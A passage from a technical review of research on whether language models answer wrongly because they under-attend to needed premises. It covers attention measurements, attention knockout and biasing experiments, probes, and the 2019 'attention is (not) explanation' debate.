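| Correct answers | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answers | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A classifier that subtracts head B's attention to the premise from head A's gets 0.20 for every correct answer and −0.20 for every wrong one, so it separates them perfectly. The total attention to the premise is the same in both cases. There is no reason to expect that raising the attention in both heads equally would improve the answers.

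The sign of a single coefficient is not reliable evidence either. If the attention of two heads rises and falls together because of something irrelevant, such as document length, a classifier can give one head a negative coefficient to cancel the shared variation. That head, on its own, may still attend more to the text when the answer is correct. To find out what a head does, researchers have to compare its attention on right and wrong answers directly, and then change that attention.

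Errors can also cause the attention pattern used to predict them. After a model writes a figure that isn't in the article, the next tokens have nothing in the article to match, and attention may shift to the model's own text. Lookback Lens averages over the whole unsupported stretch, including these later tokens.

Other signals inside a model also predict errors. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted with about 75% accuracy whether answers to factual questions were correct, using the model's activations at the first output token and no attention weights. When information about correctness is spread this widely, finding some of it in a thousand attention heads is not surprising.

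### "Do I believe that?"

The clearest case of the opposite sign is a task where the model has to confirm what a user has just stated. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X was true in 500 cases and false in 500. The correct answer is always yes, because the question is about the user's belief. The models often answered no when X was false.

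The models' written reasoning suggests that they were answering whether X is true instead of the question they were asked. Another language model sorted 9,000 samples of this reasoning, and 42.9% of them mainly checked the facts. On false claims, answers with this kind of reasoning were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. When Nguyen and Salim instructed the models not to check facts, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% across four expressions of belief, including "believe" and "think". It fell to 37.2% when they instructed the models to check facts.

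They measured the share of attention from the last token of the prompt to the claim, summed over the claim's two occurrences and averaged over all heads and layers. When the claim was false, this share was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in all ten models. They also tried to prevent the errors by suppressing attention to the claim. The table gives both results, with accuracy averaged over true and false claims.

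| Model | Attention to false claim, right answers | Attention to false claim, wrong answers | Accuracy before suppression | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.5% | 2.4% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3.5% | 5.7% | 88.1% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.3% | 2.1% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.1% | 1.6% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
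| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.3% | 1.8% | 87.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.4% | 7.1% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 8.5% | 9.8% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 40.1% | 37.7% |

The difference in attention is statistically significant in every model except Llama 3.2 3B. It remains significant in the same nine models in a regression that includes the number of tokens, so longer claims don't explain it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference at a fixed length was 0.59 percentage points, practically the same as the raw difference.

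A more plausible alternative is that the claims differ. A glaringly false claim might attract attention and also lead the model to correct it. Nguyen and Salim asked about the same claims with 18 expressions of belief, from "I vaguely remember" to "I seriously doubt", so one could compare attention to the same claim when the model answered correctly and when it didn't.

The result also does not rule out a version of the under-attention hypothesis. The words "I believe" determine the answer, although the model also needs X to detect that the two claims match. A model could therefore attend too much to X and too little to "I believe". Nguyen and Salim did not report attention to "I believe".

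### Suppressing attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim suppressed attention to the claim by subtracting a constant from its tokens' scores before softmax, in every head and layer, whenever the model generated a token. A constant of 2 reduces the softmax numerator for each of the claim's tokens to about 13.5% of its original value. A claim that had 0.10 of a head's attention would be left with about 0.015. They chose the constant for each model on 50 questions per type of claim and tested it on another 450.

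Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.5 percentage points. A model that just answered yes more often would also gain, so Nguyen and Salim applied the same suppression to questions of the form "Is it true that X?", where the correct answer to a false claim is no. Accuracy on these questions fell only from 80.7% to 79.6%, which is good evidence that attention to the claim affected this model's answers.

None of the other nine models gained more than about one point, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 2.4. Some had little room to improve, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had plenty. It also had the largest relative difference in attention, with 86% more on wrong answers, yet suppressing this attention did not improve its accuracy at all. An instruction not to check facts raised its accuracy on false claims from 33% to 96%, so its errors were easy to correct in another way. The size of the difference in attention between right and wrong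 answers poorly predicted the effect of the intervention.

One possible reason is that Nguyen and Salim measured attention from the last token of the prompt, but suppressed it only from the tokens that came afterwards. By then, the tokens of the question already contained information about the claim, and the model could get it from them. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that the claim had no influence on the errors.

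### Opposite signs in early and late layers

The direction can even differ between layers of one model. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, studied requests that contain a factual error, such as a request for the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008" (it launched in 2012). Qwen3.5-9B corrected 97.0% of such errors when the request stood alone, but only 52.3% when the request came with an ordinary task, such as writing a literature review in a given format.

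Chen and colleagues took 134 errors that the model corrected in the first case but not in the second, and compared the attention lift from the prompt's last token to the false claim across the two cases. When the model went along with the error, the lift was about 0.6 times as high in layers 3 to 11 as when it corrected the error, but 2 to 2.3 times as high in layers 19 to 27. Whether the model appears to have neglected the claim therefore depends on whether researchers look at the early or late layers.

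Chen and colleagues propose that the middle layers determine the model's response, so attention in later layers comes too late to change it. The hidden states of the two kinds of prompt were most clearly separated in the middle layers. They also added a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards correcting errors. In a trial on 20 cases, the model corrected 50% when they added the vector at layer 11, but only 5% when they added it at layer 31. This fits their account of the timing, but it doesn't test attention, because the edit changed the hidden states directly.

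The correction for length complicates the comparison, since the prompts with a task are longer. Suppose the claim takes up 16 tokens in a bare prompt of 28 tokens and in a full prompt of 63. If it gets 0.40 of the attention in both, its lift is 0.70 in the first and 1.58 in the second. The ratio between the two lifts, 2.25, would come entirely from prompt length, and it is in the range Chen and colleagues found in the late layers. The late-layer excess could therefore disappear if they compared raw shares.

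However, length can't explain why the measured ratio more than triples from early to late layers, because length multiplies the ratio by the same factor in every layer. A cleaner test would leave out the bare prompts. The model corrected about half of the errors that came with a task, so researchers could compare those prompts with the task prompts where it accepted the error.

### When to expect each sign

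Correct answers should show more attention to the context than wrong ones when the model has to find a fact in the prompt and most mistakes come from finding the wrong fact. MuSiQue questions are like this, since the model can mistake an irrelevant document for the needed one.

The sign is harder to predict when the text can prompt more than one kind of response. Attention to a false claim probably helps a model check whether the claim is true. The model should check the claim about Tesla, but checking is a mistake when the user asks "Do I believe that X?", so attention can look helpful in one study and harmful in the other. If this is right, the early layers in Chen and colleagues' study have the expected sign, and the late layers need a separate explanation, such as the one Chen and colleagues suggest about timing.

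Written reasoning can also reverse the relation between attention to the context and correctness, because the model can copy what it needs into its own text. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) examined solutions to school mathematics problems by a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which often restates the question before solving it. In the first 32 tokens after the restatement, correct solutions attended more to the restatement and wrong ones more to the original question. Because the restatement contained the same numbers, low attention to the question did not mean that the model was ignoring the information in it. Problem difficulty may also explain the result, if harder problems make the model both attend more to the question and make more errors.

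*Counting on Thinking* (2026) gives a similar example in which models count letters. While one model reasoned, its attention moved through the letters in order, then again as it rechecked. At the final answer, it attended to the counts it had written down. Across the models tested, reasoning made the answers depend more evenly on all the letters, but attention from the final answer to the original letters remained uneven. Measuring attention only at the answer would therefore miss most of the model's use of the evidence.

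For the Anne question, the hypothesis predicts less attention to "Anne is in Paris" on wrong answers. But a model that applies modus tollens mechanically also needs that sentence, so wrong answers could go with more attention to the sentence as a whole, even if the model made too little use of the word "Paris". A study of RULEBREAKERS would have to specify the words, the layers and whether attention should be higher or lower on wrong answers before measuring anything, because it could find support for either prediction among a thousand heads.

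## Errors made although the needed premise was attended to

Even a perfect measure of attention to "Anne is in Paris" might correlate only weakly with errors, because after finding that sentence the model must also represent that Anne is in Paris, combine this with the conditional and with its knowledge that Paris is in France, and use the result to choose between "Yes" and "No". The premise's share of attention mainly reflects whether the model finds it. Later steps also depend on attention, but by then the relevant weights may fall on other tokens, such as those of the question.

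A failure at any of these steps can produce the same wrong answer. In a prompt about several people, a model might find the right sentence but attach "Paris" to the wrong person. It might identify where Anne is but apply the rule without using any geographical knowledge. Or it might detect the contradiction too weakly to outweigh a bias towards answering yes, as Gemma seems to have done in RULEBREAKERS.

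*A Implies B* (2024) found that attention heads have similarly separate roles in models that answer questions from a list of rules and facts. In Gemma-2-9B, some heads locate the rule that the question is about, and others carry information about that rule to later tokens. A third group attends to the fact that determines the answer, and a fourth attends to the answer word itself. Measuring attention to the fact therefore covers only one of these groups.

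### A strong effect with a weak correlation

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, the model gives the needed premise too little attention on 100 and enough on the other 900.

| Attention to the needed premise | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (100 questions) | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Enough (900 questions) | 220 | 680 | 24% |

Low attention more than triples the error rate. Yet the correlation between low attention and error is

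$$\phi = \frac{80 \times 680 - 20 \times 220}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 300 \times 700}} \approx 0.36$$

which means that low attention accounts for only about 13% of the variation in correctness. The correlation is modest because 220 of the 300 errors occur on questions with enough attention. Even if all 100 low-attention questions failed, it would rise only to about 0.49.

Low attention isn't responsible for all 80 errors in the first row either. At the normal error rate, about 24 of them would have occurred anyway, so the excess is about 56, under a fifth of all errors. If low attention caused that excess, correcting the attention would still leave about 244 wrong answers.

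The correlation shrinks further when nearly every question gets enough attention. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 questions have low attention and 8 of those fail, while the other 990 fail at the usual 24%. Low attention is as harmful as before, but the correlation falls to about 0.13 and the excess is about 2% of all errors. If every question got enough attention, low attention could not explain any of the errors. Short prompts such as the Anne question may come close to this, whereas a model given 20 documents has many more ways to miss the one that matters.

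These figures also assume that researchers know how much attention is enough. In practice, they usually correlate errors with the attention share itself. Suppose the share is 0.02 on the 100 neglected questions and spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.25 on the other 900, where the error rate is 24% regardless of share. The correlation between share and error is then only about −0.21, because most of the variation in attention does not affect the error rate. Noise from averaging over heads would weaken the correlation further.

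A weak correlation between attention and errors could mean that attention has a large effect on a few questions or a small effect on all of them. Researchers can distinguish these cases by plotting the error rate at each level of attention and looking for a threshold.

### Attention to the evidence on wrong answers

Direct measurements suggest that models often attend to the text they need even when they answer wrongly. In *SelfElicit*, Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) measured the attention per token that models gave each sentence of the context as they produced the first token of an answer. They used HotpotQA, which marks the sentences that support each answer. In the deeper layers, these sentences received much more attention than the others, whether the answer was right or wrong, and this held across several model families.

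This is good evidence that errors don't usually happen because the model totally neglects the needed sentences. But it compares needed sentences with unneeded ones, so it doesn't show that the needed sentences got as much attention when the answer was wrong as when it was right. The averages could also hide a minority of errors in which the model did neglect the needed sentences. If 80% of the wrong answers had a lift of 6 and the rest had a lift of 1, the average would be 5.

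Liu and colleagues then marked the sentences that had received the most attention, told the model that these were important, and asked again. On HotpotQA, this raised the exact-match score of Llama 3.1 8B from 58.9% to 68.5%. Marking the whole text raised it only to 60.7%, so most of the gain came from singling out sentences. The model had thus attended to useful evidence without using it well. However, the markers may also have increased attention to those sentences, so the original level was not necessarily sufficient.

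Another approach is to leave the model nothing else to attend to. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the needed text at the start of a prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In one experiment they blocked all attention to the filler. The model could then attend to exactly the same words as in the short prompt, and only the distance between the text and the question had changed. Accuracy still fell on every task:

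| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama, 30,000 blocked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Competition from irrelevant filler can't explain these losses, because the model did not attend to it. Du and colleagues connect the losses with earlier explanations based on a positional bias acquired in training. However, blocking attention to the filler does not control how the model divides its attention within the needed text. The addition task lists 50 variables and asks for the sum of three, so the model may have attended to the wrong ones.

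In one of their examples, a model found the premises and combined two of them correctly, but then apparently failed to use the result. The problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1, and that x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2.

### Information present but unused

A model that answers wrongly while its hidden state contains the right answer must have failed at a late stage. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, looked for such cases with artificial prompts. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", continues with filler, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and asks for the value of KEY1. To make the task harder, they inserted the wrong word into the filler 12 times.

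With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of 800 such prompts correctly. In about 64% of its errors it gave another word from the list of about 50 candidates, and in the rest it gave something else, such as punctuation. Karim and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the right word from the hidden state at the point where the model answers. When the model gave a wrong candidate, the probe identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

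The right word can only have reached the answering token through attention, so the model had not missed the premise altogether. A probe on a middle layer recovered the word only 8% of the time, so it seems to arrive late, leaving the model few layers in which to use it. The word is also less often recoverable at longer distances. With 512 tokens of filler, even the final-layer probe's recovery rate fell to 39%.

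The 2% baseline makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because only two of the roughly 50 candidates are assigned to keys in each prompt. If the hidden state encoded both words but not which key each belonged to, a probe guessing between them would be right half the time. It might do better by choosing the word that the filler did not repeat. So the result is stronger evidence that "apple" was present in the hidden state than that the model had represented it as the value of KEY1.

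Karim and colleagues also restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, which put a copy near the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. At 256 tokens, where the probe did best, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 97.3%. The model could therefore do the task when the fact was close by, but restating a fact would also help a model that had missed it the first time, so the evidence that the information was present but unused comes from the probe.

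Despite the paper's title, the experiments did not measure how much attention the premise received. A head might give "apple" a small weight that delivers enough information for a trained probe to identify the word, but too little for it to beat "banana" in the output. One result suggests that attention was part of the problem. Karim and colleagues copied the output of a single late attention layer from a run with random filler into a run with misleading filler. In the best layer of each of three models, this restored 18% to 36% of the lost preference for the right word. Attention therefore delivered different information to the answering token in the two runs, even though the right word was often still recoverable.

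The pattern also appears in other tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites earlier findings that probes can sometimes reveal the correct answer while a model writes a wrong one, and evidence that hidden states from a written chain of reasoning can lead to the correct answer even when the chain ends in an error.

### Answering from memory

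A model can also attend to the supplied text and still answer from what it learned in training. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, studied questions whose answer normally appears word for word in the text. They identified an attention head that attends strongly to the answer when the model copies it. They then replaced the answer with something unrelated, such as changing "Seattle" to a dash in a sentence about where the Space Needle is. The models answered "Seattle" from memory, but the head still attended strongly to the dash.

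The head probably attended to that position because of the surrounding words, which had not changed. "Seattle" was a sensible answer, since a dash is not a location, so these cases are not errors in the ordinary sense. But they show that even when a head that normally helps to copy the answer attends strongly to a position, the content there may not determine the output.

Attention can still affect whether a model answers from the text or from memory. When Basu and colleagues increased the attention weights on the altered word in several layers, the models answered from the text on 92% of these questions. Evidently, even when one head already attended strongly to the word, more attention to it elsewhere in the model could change the answer.

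*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) draws on earlier work to describe two ways learned facts can override the supplied text even when the model attends to it. Attention heads may fail to retain what they attended to as the model writes, or the components that process each token separately may overwrite it with learned facts. When a single text conflicted with what the models had learned, four of the five models tested still followed the text at least 94% of the time, however certain the learned fact was. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, followed it 94.7% of the time on facts of low certainty but only 72.0% on facts of high certainty.

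The Anne question is difficult for the opposite reason, because the typical error is to follow the supplied sentences without using the model's stored knowledge about Paris. A model that always favored the text over its stored knowledge would do well on the Space Needle question if the text named another city, but badly on the Anne question.

### Parallel evidence from images and audio

Studies of models that process images and sound report similar failures. These studies are evidence only by analogy, because finding a region of a picture is a different task from finding a sentence.

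In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' attention to the image region containing the answer with their attention to the rest of the image. In the deeper layers, the relevant region got more attention per token even when the model answered incorrectly. Darkening the parts of the image that received little attention raised exact-match scores by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points in eight models.

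Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing answers from supplied premises in *Magnifying What Matters*, because they gave models pages of HotpotQA text as images. The models paid only modestly less attention to the evidence when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly, and the gap was clearest in two closely related models. The researchers then enlarged the needed sentences to 1.5 times normal size for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Of 1,000 answers, 21.9% changed from wrong to right and 5.5% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%.

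Almost half of the answers (46.6%) were still wrong, although the needed text was now the largest on the page. The successes are harder to interpret because larger letters are easier to read and cover more image tokens, so enlarging the text may have helped the model find and represent the evidence as well as use it.

In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about audio recordings, such as whether one sound came before another. They silenced half-second windows of each recording and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. Their scores measure influence on the answer, not attention weights. In 66.6% to 72.5% of wrong answers, the relevant sound had more influence than its duration would predict, so in most errors the model had not ignored it.

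The relevant sound accounted for a larger share of the total influence on wrong answers than on right ones in two of the models, Audio Flamingo Next (0.367 compared with 0.307) and Qwen3-Omni (0.364 compared with 0.324). But in a regression in the same paper, an increase of 0.1 in the relevant sound's share was associated with higher odds of a correct answer in all five models, by a factor of 1.06 to 1.34. The paper does not explain why the two results differ. In Audio Flamingo Next, the type of question may have affected the averages, because that model did worst on questions about order and number, which often involve several relevant sounds.

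### Telling a missed premise from a misused one

Attention alone can't separate these cases. It is more informative when researchers also change the premise to see whether the answer changes, and probe the hidden state for the fact that the premise supplies.

| What went wrong | Attention to the premise | Answer when the premise changes | Probe on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model missed the premise | Low | Stays the same | Near chance |
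| The information was present but unused | May be normal | Stays the same | Above chance |
| The model used the premise wrongly | Normal or high | Changes | Above chance |

Changing a premise disturbs the prompt less than deleting it. Karim and colleagues replaced only the value, writing "KEY1 = [REDACTED]", which kept the format the same. A probe needs a stricter comparison than random guessing, such as how well it recovers words that are in the prompt but don't answer the question. It also needs to be trained on examples from other prompts, or it may memorise the answers.

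Asking the model to repeat the premise is easier than measuring its attention directly, and it works with closed models. If the model can't repeat the premise, it probably missed it. Success is less informative, because an instruction to repeat a sentence may direct attention to it in a way the original question did not. Du and colleagues found that with 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. The model recited the problems and tried to solve them in separate runs, so its attention may have differed between the two tasks.

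Researchers can also ask the question again in a fresh prompt that contains only the needed text. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B copy out the relevant part of a long prompt and then solve the problem from its copy. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could find the text in many of the cases it had got wrong. If an answer is still wrong in the short prompt, the error is more clearly a failure of reasoning, because little else is there to distract the model.

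A fresh prompt can also remove the model's earlier mistakes. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) studied agents that look up documents over several steps. Asked to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham, one agent had already found that Eleanor de Bohun was his mother and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but it still named his mother as his aunt in all five attempts. In a separate run of the paper's own method, a model also reached a wrong interim answer although it had the necessary evidence. A new call with only the question and the source text correctly gave Mary. The model could therefore combine the evidence, so the reasoning it had written along the way probably caused the error.

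The Anne question is too short to trim, but researchers can test its steps separately. After giving the model both premises, they can ask "Where is Anne?" and, in another run, "Is Anne in France?" A model that answers "Paris" and "Yes" can find the premise and combine it with the fact that Paris is in France. If it still accepts that "Anne is not in France" follows from the premises, it is more likely to be misapplying the rule or misinterpreting the question than failing to find "Anne is in Paris".

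## Changing attention to see whether answers change

To find out whether low attention causes errors, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the answers change. Early attempts started a dispute because large changes to the attention weights often left a model's output almost the same.

### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested small models of an older kind. A recurrent network processed the text word by word in both directions, and a single attention layer combined its hidden states into a prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, answering questions about news articles and judging whether a premise supports a hypothesis.

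Their first test compared how attention and two other measures ranked the words of a text. One measure used gradients, and the other used the change in output after deleting a word. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. A τ of 0.4 means two measures put 70% of word pairs in the same order.

In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the output. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the substitutes emphasized "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. They argued that we can't use such weights to determine which word was responsible. An exception occurred when the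 model predicted diabetes from hospital notes. There, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the second test. Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the model that computes the weights, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but when predictions were equally close to the originals, the attention usually differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search.

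The study also tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. Forcing the weights to be uniform lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task, so changing the weights could hardly have mattered there. The last test gave the weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

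The remaining disagreement was partly about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace expected that if attention explained a prediction, different weights would give a different prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention can provide one explanation among several. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed using measures such as gradients instead, because they are meant to show how much each word matters.

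These results don't transfer directly to today's language models. In the old classifiers, the attention layer fed almost directly into the output. In a model with dozens of attention layers, changing the weights in one layer alters the hidden states from which later layers compute their weights, so the effect may grow or later layers may compensate for it. Many of the old tasks also had only two possible answers, so many different attention weights could produce the same answer. Neither paper tested whether attention was lower on wrong answers.

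Jain and Wallace suspected that attention weights were misleading because each hidden state already contained information from other words, which is also true of current models. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlations between the weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

### Blocking and biasing attention

The usual way to change attention in a current model is to add a number to the scores before softmax. If *s* is the score that token *i* gives token *j*, the new weight is

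$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + B_j)}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(s_{iw} + B_w)}$$

where *B* is the same constant for every token of the chosen premise and 0 for all other tokens. If the premise had an attention share *S*, its new share in that head is

$$S' = \frac{e^B S}{e^B S + 1 - S}$$

A positive *B* increases attention to the premise and a negative one reduces it, as when Nguyen and Salim suppressed attention to a stated belief. Setting *B* to −∞ blocks attention to the premise completely, because the exponential becomes 0. The table shows the effect of both edits on the hypothetical head from earlier, which gives most of its attention to the opening marker.

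| Part of the prompt | Original | Premise blocked | Bias of 2 on the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.80 | 0.842 | 0.606 |
| Conditional | 0.12 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| "Anne is in Paris" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.280 |
| Everything else | 0.03 | 0.032 | 0.023 |

A bias of 2 multiplies the premise's numerators by about 7.4, but its share of attention rises only by a factor of 5.6 because the weights must add up to 1. Everything else loses 24% of its weight. Most of the added attention comes from the opening marker because it had the most weight before the change.

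*Map the Flow* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about videos, credits Geva and colleagues (2023) with the blocking method, known as attention knockout. The study reports the effect of blocking as the percentage change in the probability of the original answer. A fall from 0.80 to 0.20, for example, is a change of −75%.

Researchers also have to decide which later tokens to block from attending to the premise. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked only the final token's attention to the question in a model that answers questions about images. Accuracy fell only from 0.588 to 0.532, because tokens between the question and the answer had already copied information from the question. Blocking a single token therefore measures how much the answer depends on that token's direct attention to the text, rather than on the text overall.

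### Controls

An edit to attention may change the answer by disturbing the model, regardless of which text it affects. Researchers can check this by making the same edit to attention on an irrelevant passage of equal length. In a longer version of the Anne prompt, they could block attention to "Tom is in Oslo" instead of "Anne is in Paris". *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) used a similar control. It blocked the attention linking an item to its associated cultural identity, then blocked the attention linking it to an unrelated identity, which should have had no effect.

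A second check is to measure attention again after the edit. If a bias doesn't change the answers, it may have barely changed the attention weights, or changed them only in layers that don't matter for the task.

The third is a task on which the model would do worse if the change in attention merely shifted it towards one answer. The Germany question serves this purpose for the France question.

Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used several such controls on Laya, a small model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. They moved the names to the wrong descriptions, so "billing" might appear beside another department's description. On 320 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the misplaced name 66.9% of the time.

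The model scores each option at a marker token in front of it. Blocking attention from these markers to the names in 4 of the 28 layers reduced the errors from 66.9% to 16.2%, so attention to the wrong text had caused most of them. Blocking attention to the question, the other options or the main text had no effect. When the names were in their proper places, the edit barely changed accuracy (from 90.3% to 90.0%), so it had not damaged the model in general.

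Khan and colleagues also compared attention weights with the effects of the edits. Average attention predicted well which layers mattered (rank correlation 0.73) but did not predict which heads did (0.01). Laya has only 421 million parameters and lets tokens attend in both directions, and the questions were synthetic, so these figures may not hold for chatbots.

### Hiding the passage from the answer options

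Putting the passage last in a multiple-choice prompt blocks some attention to it without any editing of the model. The causal mask stops the answer options from attending to the passage because they come before it, although the final token can attend to both. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) compared putting the passage before and after the options in 21 open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters, using four datasets. Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with the passage last.

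The models could repeat the options about 95% of the time when the passage came last, slightly more often than when it came first, so they still had access to the options. For Dream, a language model whose tokens can also attend to later ones, the gap between the two orders was at most 1.5 points.

Ok and Lee then blocked attention from the options to the passage in prompts with the passage first. Accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%, which is 12 points lower than with the passage last. If the edit only hid the passage from the options, the two accuracies should be similar, because in both cases the options can't attend to the passage but the final token can.

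The results for individual models suggest a reason. The paper's text gives nearly equal drops of 25 to 28 points for the three model families, but averaging its model-by-model results gives a different picture:

| Family | Models | Points lost by moving the passage to the end | Points lost by blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemma | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| Qwen | 11 | 16 | 40 |

In the Llama and Gemma models, blocking lowered accuracy about as much as moving the passage did, as the explanation predicts. It lowered accuracy far more in the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97.8% to 24.5% on science questions, which is no better than guessing among four options, although it scored about 93% with the passage last. The block must have disrupted something else in these models. Ok and Lee do not report blocking an irrelevant passage of equal length, which would have helped to detect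 this. The overall drop of 26.8 points therefore probably overstates how much the models rely on this route, and the drop of 11 to 13 points in Llama and Gemma is a better estimate.

Ok and Lee also tried to restore the missing information when the passage came last. Repeating the options after the passage, so that the second copy could attend to it, improved all 21 models and raised average accuracy from 54.54% to 62.76%. Replacing the options' hidden states with those from a prompt with the passage first added 6 points on average, but made most of the Llama models slightly worse.

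Written reasoning also narrowed the gap between the two orders, presumably because the reasoning tokens come after both the options and the passage. The gap fell from 14.7 points to 7.5 in the open-weight models and from 11.8 points to 2.0 in Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model.

This is good evidence that a total lack of attention along one route can cause errors, and that restoring the route corrects some of them. It is much weaker evidence about why the models still got 31% of questions wrong when the passage came first and the options could attend to it freely.

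Repeating text is also an easy way to test the Anne question. If a second copy of the conditional follows "Anne is in Paris", the model could use that fact when it processes the copy. But repeating text changes the prompt, as does restating a value near the question or marking a premise as a fact, so an improvement might not come from attention alone.

### More attention to function words

Increasing attention has produced less consistent results than blocking it. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a bias of up to 2 to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer. They suspected that these tokens help carry context forward through a text.

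At the strongest setting, attention to function words five tokens back rose by only 16% to 24%, although the bias multiplies each boosted word's softmax numerator by 7.4. One possible reason is that the boosted words share a denominator, which the bias also raises. If function words already had 80% of a head's attention, for instance, a bias of 2 would raise their share to only 97%.

The extra attention did not consistently help. GPT-2 and the smallest Llama 3.2 model showed no significant improvement. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse by up to 5 percentage points, though Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at longer ones. These figures measure "degradation", which the paper does not clearly define for this experiment, rather than the accuracy of answers. Dangal and Shakya also checked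 the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the bias may have had less effect on attention further back.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it. As further evidence, they compared how well two models retrieved a name from among several facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials and Llama 3.2 1B in 58.5%. Attention fell more steeply with distance in the Llama model, so its lower accuracy fits what the decline in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya say the comparison shows the opposite. A better argument for their view is that both models became more accurate at longer distances while average attention fell, but the spacing between the facts also changed.

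These were small base models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. More importantly, boosting attention to a function word such as "is", or to a comma, takes attention away from content words such as "Paris". The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a model attended more to the sentence that contains the answer.

### Steering towards supplied facts

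Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*. In one task, the prompt gives an old fact and then a new one that replaces it, and the model should answer with the new one. The researchers steered attention towards the new fact.

An earlier method, PASTA (2023), increases the relative weight of marked text in selected heads after the model has computed its attention weights. Li and colleagues' method, SEKA, edits the key vectors of the marked tokens instead:

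$$k' = k + gPk$$

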